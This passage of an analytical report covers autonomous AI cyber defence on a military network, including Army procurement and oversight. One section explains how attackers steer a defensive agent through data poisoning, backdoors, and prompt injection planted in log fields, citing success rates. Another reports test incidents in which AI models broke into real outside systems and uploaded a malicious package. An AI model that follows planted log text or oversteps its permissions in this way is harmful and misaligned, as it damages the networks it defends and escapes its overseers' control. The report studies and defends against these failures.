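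A more ambitious design uses the quality of the explanation to help decide whether the agent acts. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes a system in which one policy looks for threats and a more cautious one challenges its proposals. The system calculates a score from the strength of the evidence, the quality of the explanation and the agreement between the policies, and refers doubtful cases to a person. A midnight login to the planners' server with two plausible explanations should receive a low score and be referred to the analyst.

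Zhang and colleagues tested the system on a public dataset of attacks on internet-connected devices. It had a false positive rate of 1.8 per cent, compared with 8.4 to 11.2 per cent for three earlier systems. It caught 96.1 per cent of attacks, and 99.7 per cent of its alerts were correct. These figures imply that attacks outnumbered harmless events in the test data by about six to one. On the illustrative network, where ten events in a million are attacks, the same error rates would produce about 18,000 false alerts a day, and only one alert in 1,900 would be correct.

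## How an adversary could turn the defender's AI

The assurance case for the planners' server still needs evidence that an enemy could not steer the agent. The poisoning Hermann warned about is one of several ways an enemy could do that.

### Why the agent is worth attacking

A defensive agent reads material that attackers help to write. Every failed login, web request and email leaves a record, and whoever caused it chose part of the record's contents. Manipulating a human colleague takes social engineering, which organisations train their staff to resist, whereas anyone who can influence an agent's inputs may be able to steer how it interprets a situation (Dykstra 2026, *Accountable partial understanding*).

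The agent also holds access that an intruder would otherwise have to work for. The experiments in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) gave a defending agent a map of the network, administrative credentials and access to the monitoring tools, while the attacker had to discover the network from outside. Someone who took over that agent would start with all the defender's advantages. If copies of one agent guard hundreds of servers, a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the others.

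Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers in *A Survey on Agentic Security* and found that most attacks on AI agents succeed even when the attacker cannot see inside the model and can only send inputs and observe what happens.

### Poisoned training and reference data

To poison an agent's training, an attacker must influence some of the records it learns from, but does not need access to the computer where the training happens. *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2021) describes an attacker who already controls some computers on the network and uses them to generate activity for the defending agent to observe. The attacker has to work out which observations would bias the agent most usefully, then which actions would produce them.

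A patient intruder on the planners' network could begin with file activity too minor to raise an alert and make it look slightly more like credential theft each week. If engineers retrained the model in the summer, the records would contain months of this activity with no harm following it, and the agent would learn that it is routine. The intruder could then steal credentials in the autumn.

The defender would see very little of this. The logs accurately record what the computers did, and the retrained model might even score well if the engineers took their test cases from the same logs.

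Attackers can also corrupt what the agent looks up while it works, such as the repair schedule or its own notes on past incidents. The change takes effect at once because the agent doesn't need to be retrained. A false schedule entry would make the administrator's midnight login look like an expected repair.

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tested how well a computer's operating system can protect an agent's stored notes and settings. The operating system could block every change on the routes tested, trace who had changed what, and restore a clean copy. But it could not reliably block only the harmful changes, because the attacker makes them through the same account and files that the agent uses when it legitimately learns something. Restoring an old copy can also discard legitimate lessons.

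Defenders can also freeze the model between reviews. Checking each new version against a fixed set of past incidents would also help, provided the set never enters the training data and includes the kind of theft the attacker is preparing. The evidence on such defences is relatively thin. Shahriar and colleagues found that researchers had concentrated on injection attacks and given poisoning less attention.

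### Activity shaped to look normal

To evade detection, attackers need to control only their own behaviour. They might use programs already installed on the network, which *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) describes as an established way to blend in. An intruder with the administrator's password could wait for a scheduled repair and log in from the usual workstation. The defender would see routine maintenance, or a few events that score too low to matter.

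Under the decision rule, an intruder can look somewhat suspicious without triggering action, as long as *p* stays below the threshold. With the scores used earlier, the threshold for isolating the server is 10 per cent in peacetime and 50 to 75 per cent during an operation. The higher threshold protects the planners from a needless outage at dawn, but it also lets an intruder behave more suspiciously then without being cut off.

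Agents that practise against predictable attackers are especially easy to evade. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) describes a simulator that Nyberg and colleagues also used, and reports tests of several defending agents against an attacker that had learned by trial and error. Every defender's score fell significantly. The learned attacker reached more of its goals on average than any other attacker, while the defenders completely blocked an attacker that searched the network in a fixed order. An agent trained with false alerts still did best, so realistic training helped but did not remove the problem.

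Decoys are a useful addition, because even an intruder who imitates the administrator perfectly may open one.

### Instructions hidden in logs and messages

Prompt injection affects agents built on language models, which receive evidence and instructions as the same kind of text. An attacker only needs to control a field that the defender's systems record, such as the user name in a failed login. On the planners' server, the attacker could use that field to plant a false note about an approved repair, which the agent would find while looking for an explanation of the midnight copying. The note would be visible in the log, but an analyst who read only the agent's summary might miss it.

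Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, planted four kinds of text in records of attacks and gave them to GPT-4o-mini, a small language model acting as a security analyst. Blunt orders to ignore previous instructions never made it label an attack harmless. False claims of authority, such as a note that seemed to come from the security team, succeeded 68 per cent of the time when the model had no special protection. Text that imitated the end of the log and then gave a verdict spoiled 96 per cent of summaries. The model usually omitted the attack or played it down without labelling it harmless, so a monitor that checked only the labels would have missed almost all of these failures.

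The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the four kinds of text.

| Model's task | No defences | Log text marked as untrusted | Marked, with suspicious phrases removed | Marked, with answers limited to set choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label an event | 21 | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Summarise an incident | 38 | 31 | 19 | 16 |
| Recommend a response | 21 | 13 | 9 | 8 |
| Average | 27 | 17 | 13 | 12 |

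The averages make the defences look stronger than they are, because they include blunt and disguised orders, which rarely or never worked and which a competent attacker would not use. Even when answers were limited to set choices, the imitation log ending spoiled 38 per cent of summaries, and false authority caused 33 per cent of attacks to be labelled harmless. False authority had succeeded only 15 per cent of the time with marking alone, so adding a defence can make a particular attack more likely to succeed.

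A plausible false explanation can manipulate an AI agent more effectively than a direct order. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues studied agents that diagnose and repair faults in computer services. An outsider with no privileged access sent requests that caused errors and left a false explanation of the fault in the error logs, along with a harmful "repair", such as returning to an old version of a program with a known security hole. In 180 trials across three applications, the agents adopted the harmful repair 90 per cent of the time. Standard injection phrases failed every time in the same setting, and the agents recognised about half of those attempts as malicious.

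A person who had to approve the repair might not have caught the lie. The agents often added accurate details of their own, such as the exact version of the software on the server, which made the false diagnosis more convincing.

Some newer models resist planted commands much better. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted commands in cloud logs and gave eight models tools that appeared to run them. Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command in 86.2 per cent of trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran it in 160 trials. But Sonnet ran other dangerous commands in 19.4 per cent of those trials and ran none when the logs were harmless, so the planted text apparently still influenced it. It recognised an injection in 72 per cent of the trials, which suggests that noticing an attack does not guarantee a safe response.

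Shah calculates that zero failures in 160 trials is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.3 per cent, and an attacker can try again with almost no effort. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of working, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The filters that Shah tested detected at most one of the 32 planted texts in logs, although they detected the same texts when given them alone. Pasquini and colleagues had much better results with a filter that keeps outsiders' words from the model by replacing each field an outsider can fill with a neutral label such as "User#12". When they repeated the attacks with this filter in place, none succeeded, and the agents could still do their normal work.

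That method suits fault repair, where a stranger's exact words rarely matter, but in network defence those words are often the evidence. As Pandey and Bhujang point out, a single web request can contain both an attack and the text that excuses it, so removing the words may hide the attack. As a compromise, a separate program that cannot follow written instructions could examine the raw text and pass the agent only a category, such as "attempted database attack". The quality of those categories would then limit how well the agent could perform.

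### A compromised model or software supplier

An attacker who compromises a supplier can tamper with the agent before the military receives it. *PNAct* (2025) describes a user who outsources an agent's training, or downloads a finished model, without knowing that an attacker has built in a backdoor. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the agent observes a particular trigger.

The attacker may need little control. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), the attacker provides only another agent that takes part in the victim's training, with the same access as a harmless one. That agent's behaviour rewards the victim for learning the backdoor. Autonomous defenders usually practise against software attackers, so someone who supplied the practice attacker might be able to plant a backdoor in the same way. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) also describes methods that insert a backdoor after training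 by changing the model's parameters directly. A review of the training data would not reveal such a backdoor.

The agent would pass the defender's tests until the trigger appeared. Suppose the trigger is a particular sequence of five consecutive moves from a repertoire of 50. There are 50⁵, or about 312 million, possible sequences. If each test trial tried one at random, 300,000 trials would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of including the trigger, while the attacker, who knows the sequence, would need only one attempt.

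*Plan2Cleanse* and *PolicyGuard* (2026) propose defences that operate while the agent is running. *PolicyGuard* assumes that the buyer cannot inspect the model's parameters and tries to detect when an observation has activated a backdoor. This is a sensible second line of defence, but the buyer has to put the agent into use before knowing whether it has a backdoor.

Buyers have few ways to settle the question earlier. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) warn in *SAFE-AI*, a guide from the research organisation MITRE, that most organisations will acquire large language models with "little or no method of determining the risks". Hochenberg (2026) reports in *CECOM ASIC hosts Summer 2026 System Security Engineering Forum* that the US Army's Dyadikos tool examines compiled software for malicious code in minutes, a job that can take weeks by hand. Such a check could expose a tampered program,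 but a backdoor in a model's parameters need not contain any malicious code.

An attacker can also tamper with the software around the model without changing the model itself. Shah cites an incident in which someone tampered with a code editor extension to instruct Amazon Q Developer, an AI programming assistant, to delete stored data, shut down servers and remove user accounts.

### Theft of the agent's credentials

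An attacker who has the agent's password or digital key can give commands in its name without deceiving the AI. The defender would see an authorised account using its normal permissions. If the attacker revoked the administrator's certificate, the log would list this as the agent's action, and an analyst used to the agent acting at night might not investigate further.

The usual defences are to make credentials expire quickly, tie them to one machine and record the agent's commands in a log the agent cannot alter. A command in that log with no matching decision in the agent's own records would then reveal the theft. This check fails if the thief also controls the agent's machine, because the thief could use it to produce both the false command and a matching record.

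*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system for cloud engineering that combines identity checks, narrow permissions and isolation. In its evaluation, every run ended in a verified deployment or a recorded failure. This is good evidence that such agents can fail in an orderly way, but weaker evidence that they can resist an attacker.

An alternative is to assume that the theft has happened. Burbano's *WIP: Steerability of Autonomous Cyber-Defense Agents by Meta-Attackers* examines how far an attacker who has partly compromised a defensive agent can steer it. It aims to identify the components that would give an attacker the greatest advantage, so that defenders can strengthen those first.

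### Provoking the defender into shutting down its own services

An enemy can also do damage by giving an agent that is working as intended a good reason to shut something down. Ordinary automation has long had this weakness. If a rule locks an account after five wrong passwords, anyone who knows the commander's user name can lock the commander out.

An attacker needs to control only some activity that a defensive agent treats as a sign of intrusion. Dykstra notes that such an attacker might get the agent to block a legitimate service or revoke the wrong credentials without compromising the agent itself. According to Zhang and colleagues, sophisticated attackers disturb monitoring data in ways that make automated defences overreact. An attacker with access to the sensors could go further. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*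 (2019) considers false readings that make clean computers look compromised and compromised ones look clean.

An intruder who controls one ordinary workstation on the air planners' network, but cannot break into their server, could still cause an outage. Shortly before take-off, the intruder could make a conspicuous attempt to attack the server, prompting the agent to isolate it. Afterwards, the analyst would find accurate logs, a justified alert and an agent that followed its policy. Hermann's condition that no adversary has hijacked the system would still be satisfied.

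Language models may be easy to provoke into wrong actions. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) put four of them in charge of simulated incidents in which an attacker stole credentials and moved through a network. The models could isolate computers, block web domains and reset users' accounts. Each handled 40 incidents, and whenever they acted, they correctly identified the real threat. But they took at least one wrong action in 45 to 82.5 per cent of incidents, with roughly four wrong actions for every ten correct ones. Only 38 to 54 per cent of their actions followed a check of trusted evidence about the target.

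The most effective planted text, which fitted the context, led a model to act on its contents in 15 to 25 per cent of cases. Most of the wrong actions therefore seem to have come from the models acting too quickly rather than from the planted text. The experiment cannot establish this firmly, because every incident contained planted text and the measure counted only actions that copied something from it. The scoring scheme also gave no penalty for missing an attack and capped the penalty for wrong actions. DeepSeek 3.2 scored highest despite acting wrongly in 65 per cent of incidents.

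Provocation can also make the agent overestimate *p*. Suppose a certain pattern of evidence has meant a real intrusion in eight cases out of ten. Then *p* is 80 per cent, and the agent will isolate the server even during an operation, when the threshold is 75 per cent. If an enemy starts staging the same pattern as often as real intrusions produce it, then of every 18 alerts, eight are real, two are innocent and eight are staged. The true value of *p* falls to 8/18, or 44 per cent, but an agent that relies on the old records will still estimate 80 per cent and isolate the server.

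If engineers corrected the estimate, the agent would stop isolating the server on that evidence, but it would also ignore the eight real intrusions. By staging false attacks, the enemy either causes outages or makes the agent less likely to respond to real attacks.

The best defence is to choose a response that gives the enemy little. If the agent blocks the workstation that launched the staged attack, the planners keep their server and the intruder loses a foothold. This fails if the intruder is using a workstation the planners need. Defenders must also know what depends on anything an agent can remove. Nyberg and colleagues at first let their agents delete user accounts, which no enemy had provoked them to do, and list this among the experiment's mishaps under the heading "Load-bearing User Accounts".

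### What the main protections leave open

The table applies the main protections to the planners' server.

| Protection | Use on the server | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | Record the origin of each log, schedule entry and model version, and who could have changed it | An attacker's staged activity produces genuine logs |
| Separating instructions from data | Mark log text as untrusted, or give the agent only set categories | The model may obey marked text, and categories may omit evidence |
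| Least privilege | Let the agent block workstations but not isolate the server | An attacker can still misuse the remaining permissions |
| Independent sensors | Confirm the server's alerts with a monitor elsewhere on the network | Both sensors will detect a staged attack, because the activity is real |
| Adversarial testing | Have specialists try to deceive the agent before and after each change | An enemy may find something the testers did not try |

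Provenance and independent sensors work well against forged records, because an attacker would have to falsify two systems instead of one to make a clean server look compromised. But sensors that send their readings through the same database are not independent of an attacker who controls it. DISA's plan to combine its data makes that independence harder to achieve.

Least privilege works even when nobody notices the attack. Shah recommends a separate check on each command the agent proposes, which would allow reading, require a person's approval for changes and block the most dangerous commands. This would have prevented most of the attacks in Shah's tests. It would also prevent the agent from isolating the planners' server before the analyst arrived, which it was given autonomy to do.

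The US Army's ARGUS tool runs more than 1,000 tests on language models before deployment, covering prompt injection, bias and harmful content, Hochenberg reports. It can also block malicious inputs and outputs during use. Adversarial tests need constant updating, because old attacks can be a poor guide to current weaknesses. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from earlier research, and it predicted that blunt orders would work 92 per cent of the time on unprotected event labelling. They never worked on the real model, so a team relying on the simulation would have prepared for the wrong attack.

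Using several protections together is sensible, since Shahriar and colleagues found no single defence that was strong in every important respect. They also found that stronger protection consistently made agents slower and more expensive to run. For a defender whose main advantage is speed, each extra check reduces that advantage.

### Certifying the agent or limiting the damage

An official might want a certificate that no adversary has hijacked the agent, and engineers can prove parts of that claim. A digital signature can show that the model on the server is the one the testers examined, and access records can show which machine used its credentials. If engineers had a complete list of the fields outsiders can fill, they could also show that outsiders' text never reaches the model. Pasquini and colleagues' filter needed between 12 and 132 templates for each application, so such a list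 is feasible for a modest system.

But the signature would also match if the supplier had put in a backdoor before the tests. Passing those tests is weak evidence against a backdoor whose trigger only the attacker knows. The agent may also read poisoned data an hour after the official signs, and an adversary can provoke it into acting without hijacking it. An official could therefore certify that particular components are intact, but could not honestly certify that no enemy is influencing the agent's decisions.

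A weaker claim is that even a hijacked agent could do only limited harm. To test this, the official assumes that the enemy fully controls the agent and works out what its permissions would allow. An agent allowed to isolate any of 40 planning servers during an operation could isolate them all, doing at least 40 × 30 = 1,200 units of harm on the earlier scale, and probably more because the planners would have no other server to move to. If a separate system limits the agent to blocking three workstations an hour, at one unit each, it could do at most 24 units of harm in an eight-hour night, less than the 30 units from wrongly isolating one planning server.

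Even that calculation needs care, because an enemy would not choose workstations at random and might get the duty analyst's blocked first. The limit must therefore also stop the agent from blocking important machines. The limit and any kill switch or undo function must operate outside the agent.

Limits on what the agent can do also don't stop it from failing to act. A hijacked agent could take no action and describe an intrusion as a routine repair. If analysts see only the alerts it passes on, the harm could be limited only by what the intruder can do. Some alerts must therefore reach analysts by another route, and reviewing them takes up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

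With that second route in place, the weaker claim fits the existing authorisation process fairly well, because authorizing officials already accept remaining risk. An official could reasonably accept 24 units of harm on a bad night. The same reasoning gives little reassurance about the rule-writing agent that Hermann eventually wants, because a hijacked version could write a rule that shuts down much of the network.

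## Limits built into the system while it runs

An official who cannot vouch for an agent as a whole can still let it take some actions without human approval. The agent guarding the air planners' server might be allowed to block an unfamiliar workstation for half an hour but need an analyst's approval to isolate the server. The US Army is trying to buy a system with such adjustable limits in Project Griffin, its pilot of AI agents that respond to attacks.

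### What the Army asked for in Project Griffin

In August 2026, the Army asked companies for a system called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON). Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* reproduces the official notice, which describes IRON as the "core decision-making context filter" for defensive action on the Army's part of the military network. IRON would take in alerts from many sensors and respond automatically when activity met specified thresholds, for example by isolating a computer or blocking traffic.

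IRON would act through "policy enforcement points", security tools the Army already has, such as the antivirus program Microsoft Defender. Lawrence reported that there are seven kinds of command for now, ranging from temporary firewall blocks to patching vulnerabilities. Administrators must be able to set, adjust and audit the confidence thresholds for different levels of response. The Army also wants a "master kill switch", an undo function and a complete audit trail. Because IRON's commands would pass through separate tools, the Army could set limits in those tools that an enemy who hijacked IRON could not change.

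In October 2026 the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, a technology services company, for a pilot worth a combined $2.6 million, according to ExecutiveGov. The sum is small for software that might one day act across the Army's whole network, so the pilot is best seen as an experiment. Amazon had attended the April exercise that led to the project. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said this first award was for the "take action element", which would respond "within prescribed parameters of a human operator, or even in conjunction with that", MeriTalk reported.

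The Army is therefore buying software that can act alone before deciding how often to let it do so. In August Pugh spoke of agents that would respond with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future even autonomously", according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. In October the Army was still working out which responses to allow. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said the question would be "are we as humans ready to let the agent actually take action?", quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*.

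### Granting authority one action at a time

For the planners' server, a hypothetical set of permissions might look like this.

| Action | In peacetime | During an operation | If the agent is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant a decoy file | Acts alone | Acts alone | Almost no harm |
| Block an unfamiliar workstation for 30 minutes | Acts alone, up to three an hour | The same, except for workstations the planners have listed as essential | Someone loses half an hour's work |
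| Revoke an administrator's certificate | Acts alone if another administrator is on duty | Asks first | Nobody may be able to repair the server |
| Isolate the server | Acts alone above a set threshold | Asks first | Aircraft may miss their take-off |
| Patch the planning software | Asks first | Not allowed | The software may stop working |

An official could fill in most of this table without knowing how well the agent detects intruders. The entries depend mainly on what each action would disrupt and how quickly someone could reverse it, which the planners and their administrators can work out in advance. For example, an agent that detects intruders poorly can still be allowed to plant decoys, but no agent should patch software that planners are using an hour before take-off. Officials can therefore set the agent's authority action by action even when no test settles whether it is trustworthy.

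The top row resembles another project the Army has planned. Pugh told reporters that "agentic deception" would lure attackers away from the Army's "crown jewels" so that they used up their AI budget elsewhere. Deception may be one of the safest uses to start with.

### Setting and checking the confidence threshold

A confidence threshold is useful only if the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right, a property called calibration. Suppose administrators set the threshold for isolating a server at 75 per cent, the level the decision rule gave for the dawn operation. If the agent is right only half the time when it reports 75 per cent, it will isolate the server on evidence too weak to justify doing so.

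A good overall record can hide this fault. Suppose the agent has isolated 100 computers. In 80 cases it reported 99 per cent confidence and was right 79 times. In the other 20 it reported 75 per cent and was right eight times. Its overall accuracy of 87 per cent seems comfortably above the threshold, but it was right in only 40 per cent of the doubtful cases. Administrators therefore have to check the cases close to the threshold separately, and they may not have many. With only 20, the agent's true accuracy in such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 64 per cent, and even 64 per cent is too low here.

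Army leaders have also considered changing the limits in wartime, evidently to give agents more freedom when attacks might come too fast for people to handle. After the April exercise, Pugh asked whether the degree of human involvement should vary, since in a conflict "perhaps there's a different risk appetite". Eubank told his staff to work out a "risk acceptance continuum", according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*.

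That makes sense for blocking workstations, but under the earlier scores, the threshold for isolating the planners' server is higher during an operation than in peacetime. The harm from an outage grows 30-fold during an operation, so the threshold would return to its peacetime level only if the harm from waiting grew as much. A single wartime setting that loosened every limit would give the agent more freedom to isolate the server just when the planners most needed it. The continuum would work better if each action had its own setting and someone told the administrators which servers an operation depended on.

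### What a kill switch can stop

The kill switch in the Army's request would stop pending autonomous actions "at higher tiers within seconds". An action that IRON has already carried out is no longer pending, so it stays in force until someone reverses it. Under this description, minor actions could also continue after someone presses the switch.

If an agent issues 50 commands a second and a person takes a minute to notice a problem, the agent will have sent 3,000 commands by then. It will send another 250 if the stop switch takes five seconds to work. An instantaneous switch would prevent only 250 of those 3,250 commands.

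An agent that issues *r* commands a second sends *r* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂) commands before it stops, where *t*₁ is the time someone takes to notice and *t*₂ is the time the stop takes. Reducing *r* is usually easier than making people notice faster. If the enforcement points accept one command every ten seconds, the same 65 seconds allow six or seven commands instead of 3,250. But an agent limited in this way will respond slowly to an attack on hundreds of computers at once.

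Another method is to hold each major action in a queue for, say, 30 seconds, so that the switch can be used to cancel it before it runs. The delay helps only if someone is watching the queue. It also gives the intruder an extra half minute, but that is short compared with the twenty minutes an analyst might need to investigate.

Software could also trip the switch automatically, for example after ten isolations in an hour. This would be much faster than waiting for a person, but an attacker who learned the limit could stage ten intrusions to turn the agent off. After an automatic stop, the agent should therefore keep recommending actions to analysts, and the system should alert them that the agent can no longer act alone.

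Stopping an agent partway through a task can itself do harm. To move the planners' server to a safer part of the network, an agent might first disconnect it and then reconnect it elsewhere. If the agent were stopped between those two commands, the server would be left without a connection. Developers need to group such commands so that the system either completes them all or undoes the ones it has already run.

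### What undo cannot restore

The undo function would reverse commands that the agents had sent to the enforcement points. This works well for a firewall block, where the previous setting is known. A temporary block is better still because it ends by itself even if nobody notices it was a mistake, but a patient intruder can wait for it to expire.

But reversing a command may not reverse its consequences. Suppose the planners must send out the final plan by 04:45. The agent wrongly isolates their server at 04:40, and an analyst reconnects it at 04:50 with every file intact. The agent has met the ten-minute limit in the assurance case, but the aircraft have missed their slot and the tanker that was to refuel them has gone. At midnight, the same outage might have done no harm. Whether an action is reversible depends partly on when it happens, so an official cannot make that judgement once for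 each type of command.

Some consequences do not depend on deadlines. Restarting a computer to install a patch erases its working memory, which may hold the only trace of an intruder's program. Isolating a server can reveal to the intruder that defenders have noticed, and reconnecting the server does not undo that. If an analyst mistakenly reverses a correct isolation, the intruder regains access.

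Undoing many commands at once is also harder than undoing one. After 3,250 commands, administrators might already have repaired some computers by hand, and restoring the old settings could overwrite their repairs. The Army could test this during the pilot by having IRON make many deliberate mistakes on a copy of the network, letting administrators start repairs, and then measuring how long it takes to get everything working again.

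### What the audit trail is for

The Army's notice requires IRON to create and update a service ticket, the record a technical support team keeps of a job, for every action it takes. At 50 commands a second, IRON would create 180,000 tickets an hour, far too many for anyone to read as they arrived. The tickets would therefore be a poor means of supervision, but they would help investigators reconstruct an incident and help administrators check thresholds, provided that someone later recorded whether each action had been right.

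A record of actions also leaves out decisions not to act. IRON would need to record the alerts it dismissed, with its confidence in each, so that analysts could examine a sample. They should also compare its tickets with the enforcement points' own logs.

### Task Force Lexington

Army Cyber Command has agents working on its network and a procedure for loosening their limits. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a team of about ten people who build AI agents for particular jobs, such as host analyst or data engineer. By August the command had 17 "agentic mission elements" searching the network every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*. By October the task force had mapped out an entire cyber protection team of agents.

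The procedure imitates how the Army trains people. Eubank explained in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026) that each agent has a work role and a job qualification record, and that a person watches it on its missions. The agents first practise in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes should do no damage. The team then gradually lets them work on the Army's network, while people check the results and retrain the agents. "As they get trained and learn, we open the framework up," Eubank said, as quoted in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026).

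*US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board within the command decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised. This resembles Hermann's phased path, with a named body responsible for each step. In October 2026, people still reviewed all the agents' work. Eubank had said in August that the command had not let any agent "assume risk" on its own behalf.

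It is less clear how much of this review happens before the agents act. In August Eubank said that humans were "in and on the loop". In October he said that all work had a human in the loop and that each machine team checked in with its human team daily, but a daily check-in is too late to approve what an agent has already done. His statements could both be true if the agents search logs freely but ask before they change anything.

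Comparing agents to new recruits supports giving them few permissions at first, but is less helpful for deciding when to give them more. According to Eubank, an agent that makes a mistake learns the right way and "re-trains itself". Its record then describes an earlier version of the model, whereas a soldier's service record still applies after a correction. The board could move an agent back a step after each retraining until it had successfully repeated its old cases.

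Eubank also said that none of the agents "have strayed to this point". But people have reviewed everything the agents did, so this is limited evidence that the agents would behave the same way unsupervised.

### When AI companies' tests reached real systems

Several AI companies discovered in 2026 that their sandboxes had not contained their models. In September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which examines four cases where its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

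Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning not what its developers intended. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, but the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported. An OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a machine learning company. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's purchases of defensive cyber tools, called the attack a "reality check" and pointed out that it was unintended, whereas an adversary would be trying to do harm.

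*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor who advocates a moratorium on AI development, as saying that AI systems had "knowingly" attacked unintended targets. His claim is somewhat stronger than Anthropic's account, which is that its models broke into the companies after failing to give enough weight to evidence that the targets were real.

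In Anthropic's cases, the testers told the models they were isolated but had left a connection open. The cases show that testers cannot count on a model to notice such a mistake and stop, but they are poor evidence that models can break out of a working sandbox. Task Force Lexington could reduce the risk of an open connection by testing for one from inside its sandbox before each session and by having a separate device block all outgoing traffic.

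The incidents are weaker evidence of how a military defender would behave in operation. The testers had given the models offensive tasks that included breaking into computers. IRON is supposed to have seven kinds of command, none of which should let it upload a malicious package. Eubank has also deliberately avoided commercial frontier models for his command's agents, citing their cost and the lack of AI governance, but the models he uses instead may not behave more cautiously. The four incidents also don't establish a failure rate without the total number of tests.

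An agent that defends the planners' server needs access to the real network, so it cannot work in a sandbox. Its permissions must limit what it can do, as the sandbox did during training. If the agent mistakes a real operation for an exercise, it should still be unable to isolate the server without approval.

### What a person adds when requests come fast

Human approval is the limit officials mention most often, and it weakens as agents get faster. Eubank said an agent could complete in two days work that took an analytics support officer six months, or roughly 130 working days. If checking the work takes a tenth as long as doing it by hand, a reviewer needs 13 days for every two days of the agent's output. The command would need six or seven reviewers for each agent, or the reviewers would have to skim. This is a rough estimate from one striking example, and some results are much quicker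 to check than to produce. But for one reviewer to keep up, checking the work would have to take less than a sixtieth of the time a person would need to do it.

The same problem arises when analysts approve actions, and they have less time. An analyst who receives 40 requests an hour has 90 seconds for each, which is enough to read the agent's summary but not to call the administrator. If the agent is right 99 times out of 100, an analyst who approves everything will be right just as often and may see little reason to check more carefully. The summary can also mislead the analyst, as Pasquini and colleagues showed in experiments that produced convincing false diagnoses.

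Stuart Nelson of Plexal, a British innovation company, made the general argument that human oversight may not scale to agents that assess, decide and act, because people cannot respond fast enough. He also warned that the explanations people rely on are often AI-generated and can hide flaws. LASR, a British AI security research initiative, published his article, *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), which argues these points but does not measure them.

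Army Cyber Command could measure the problem by mixing deliberately wrong requests in with the real ones and ensuring that the wrong ones could not take effect. If analysts approved 30 of 100 wrong requests, they would be catching about 70 per cent of errors. Repeating the test at 10, 20 and 40 requests an hour would show how quickly that percentage fell as the workload rose.

Nelson still considers human approval a necessary safeguard, because someone must be accountable when AI makes a wrong decision. The Swedish tests, in which people outperformed the automated defenders, are also evidence that human judgement is valuable. But those people were doing the whole job themselves, and might have done worse if they had spent two hours approving an agent's requests.

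Defenders of approval can also answer the objection that it is too slow by requiring it less often. Nelson recommends systems that escalate decisions "only when it truly matters". If the agent may block workstations on its own and needs approval only to isolate the planners' server, the analyst might get two requests a night and have time to telephone the planners about both. This is probably the best use of human approval, but it works only if the limits on minor actions are good enough that nobody has to watch every one. An enemy could also stage attacks on many important servers so that the analyst overlooks the one request that matters.

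The designers must then decide what happens when nobody answers a request for approval. If the agent does nothing without approval, an enemy can protect an intrusion by keeping the analyst busy. If it goes ahead after five minutes, an unanswered request only delays the action by that long. For the planners' server during an operation, waiting is probably the better default, with the agent blocking the suspicious workstation in the meantime.

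### Why attacking agents get more freedom

In their survey, Shahriar and colleagues found that defensive agents were generally less autonomous than offensive ones because they often had to wait for a person's approval. They distinguished four levels of autonomy. At level 0 a system only makes recommendations, and at level 1 it assists a human operator. At level 2 it carries out parts of a job but needs approval at critical points, and at level 3 it does the whole job with little or no human involvement.

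These levels describe the authority that designers gave a system, so the finding does not mean that AI is worse at defence. The same model could be at level 1 in one product and level 3 in another. The survey covers published research, which may differ from what armed forces use.

Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), four researchers at the US Army's cyber institute at West Point, offer one explanation in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*. They argue that an individual can launch automated attacks with very little infrastructure, whereas automated defence requires extensive integration, validation and coordination within an organisation. They drew their conclusions from three months of expert discussions and a literature review. The planners' server fits their argument because an attacker needs one way in, while the defender needs a current operations schedule and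 permissions from two authorizing officials.

Feedback probably matters too. An attacking agent can usually tell at once whether it has broken in, and can try again if it fails. A defending agent that isolates a server may never learn whether there was an intruder, and its mistakes harm its own side.

An attacking armed force has more to lose than a criminal, because its agent might disable a hospital that shares a network with the target. Army Cyber Command is nevertheless seeking offensive agents through a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. Documents that Biddle obtained describe agents "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures" and neutralise targets, which could mean disabling them temporarily or completely, or deleting them. The programme is at an early stage, and Eubank, the head of the command, said in October that a human was in the loop for all work.

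## Who answers for a decision no person made

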